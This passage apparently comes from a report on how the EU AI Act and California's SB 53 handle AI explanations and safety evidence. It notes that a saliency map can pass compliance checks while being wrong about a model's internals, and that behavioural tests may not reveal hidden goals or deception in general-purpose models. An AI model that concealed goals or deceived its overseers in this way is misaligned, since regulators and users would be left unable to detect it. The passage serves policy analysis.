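- Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to help make decisions must explain the system's role, and the main elements of the decision, to the people affected (Article 86).

According to the passages Mahale quotes from the Act as amended in 2026, the documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. A circuit could be part of such a description, but the passages don't require a circuit, a faithfulness score, a random control or agreement between two analysts. Mahale's acceptance rule is a proposal for judging such evidence, not a legal requirement.

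Under Article 14, human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the article sets no threshold for an explanation's accuracy and no method for checking it. A provider could offer a saliency map, even though such maps can look plausible for a network with random weights. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), written before the amendment, turns the Act's transparency duties into practical checks. One is whether the system uses a recognised method to give explanations that people can understand. An explanation can pass that check and still be wrong about what happens inside the model.

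Article 55 of the Act separately covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, which is closer to hidden goals and deception. Seth and Sankarapu judge that the evidence accepted under it consists of behavioural tests and documentation. California's SB 53 also covers catastrophic risks, but it relies on disclosure. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required third-party safety assessments.

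Even if a law required proof that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, verifying such a claim would be technically difficult. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes this task as "currently largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download.
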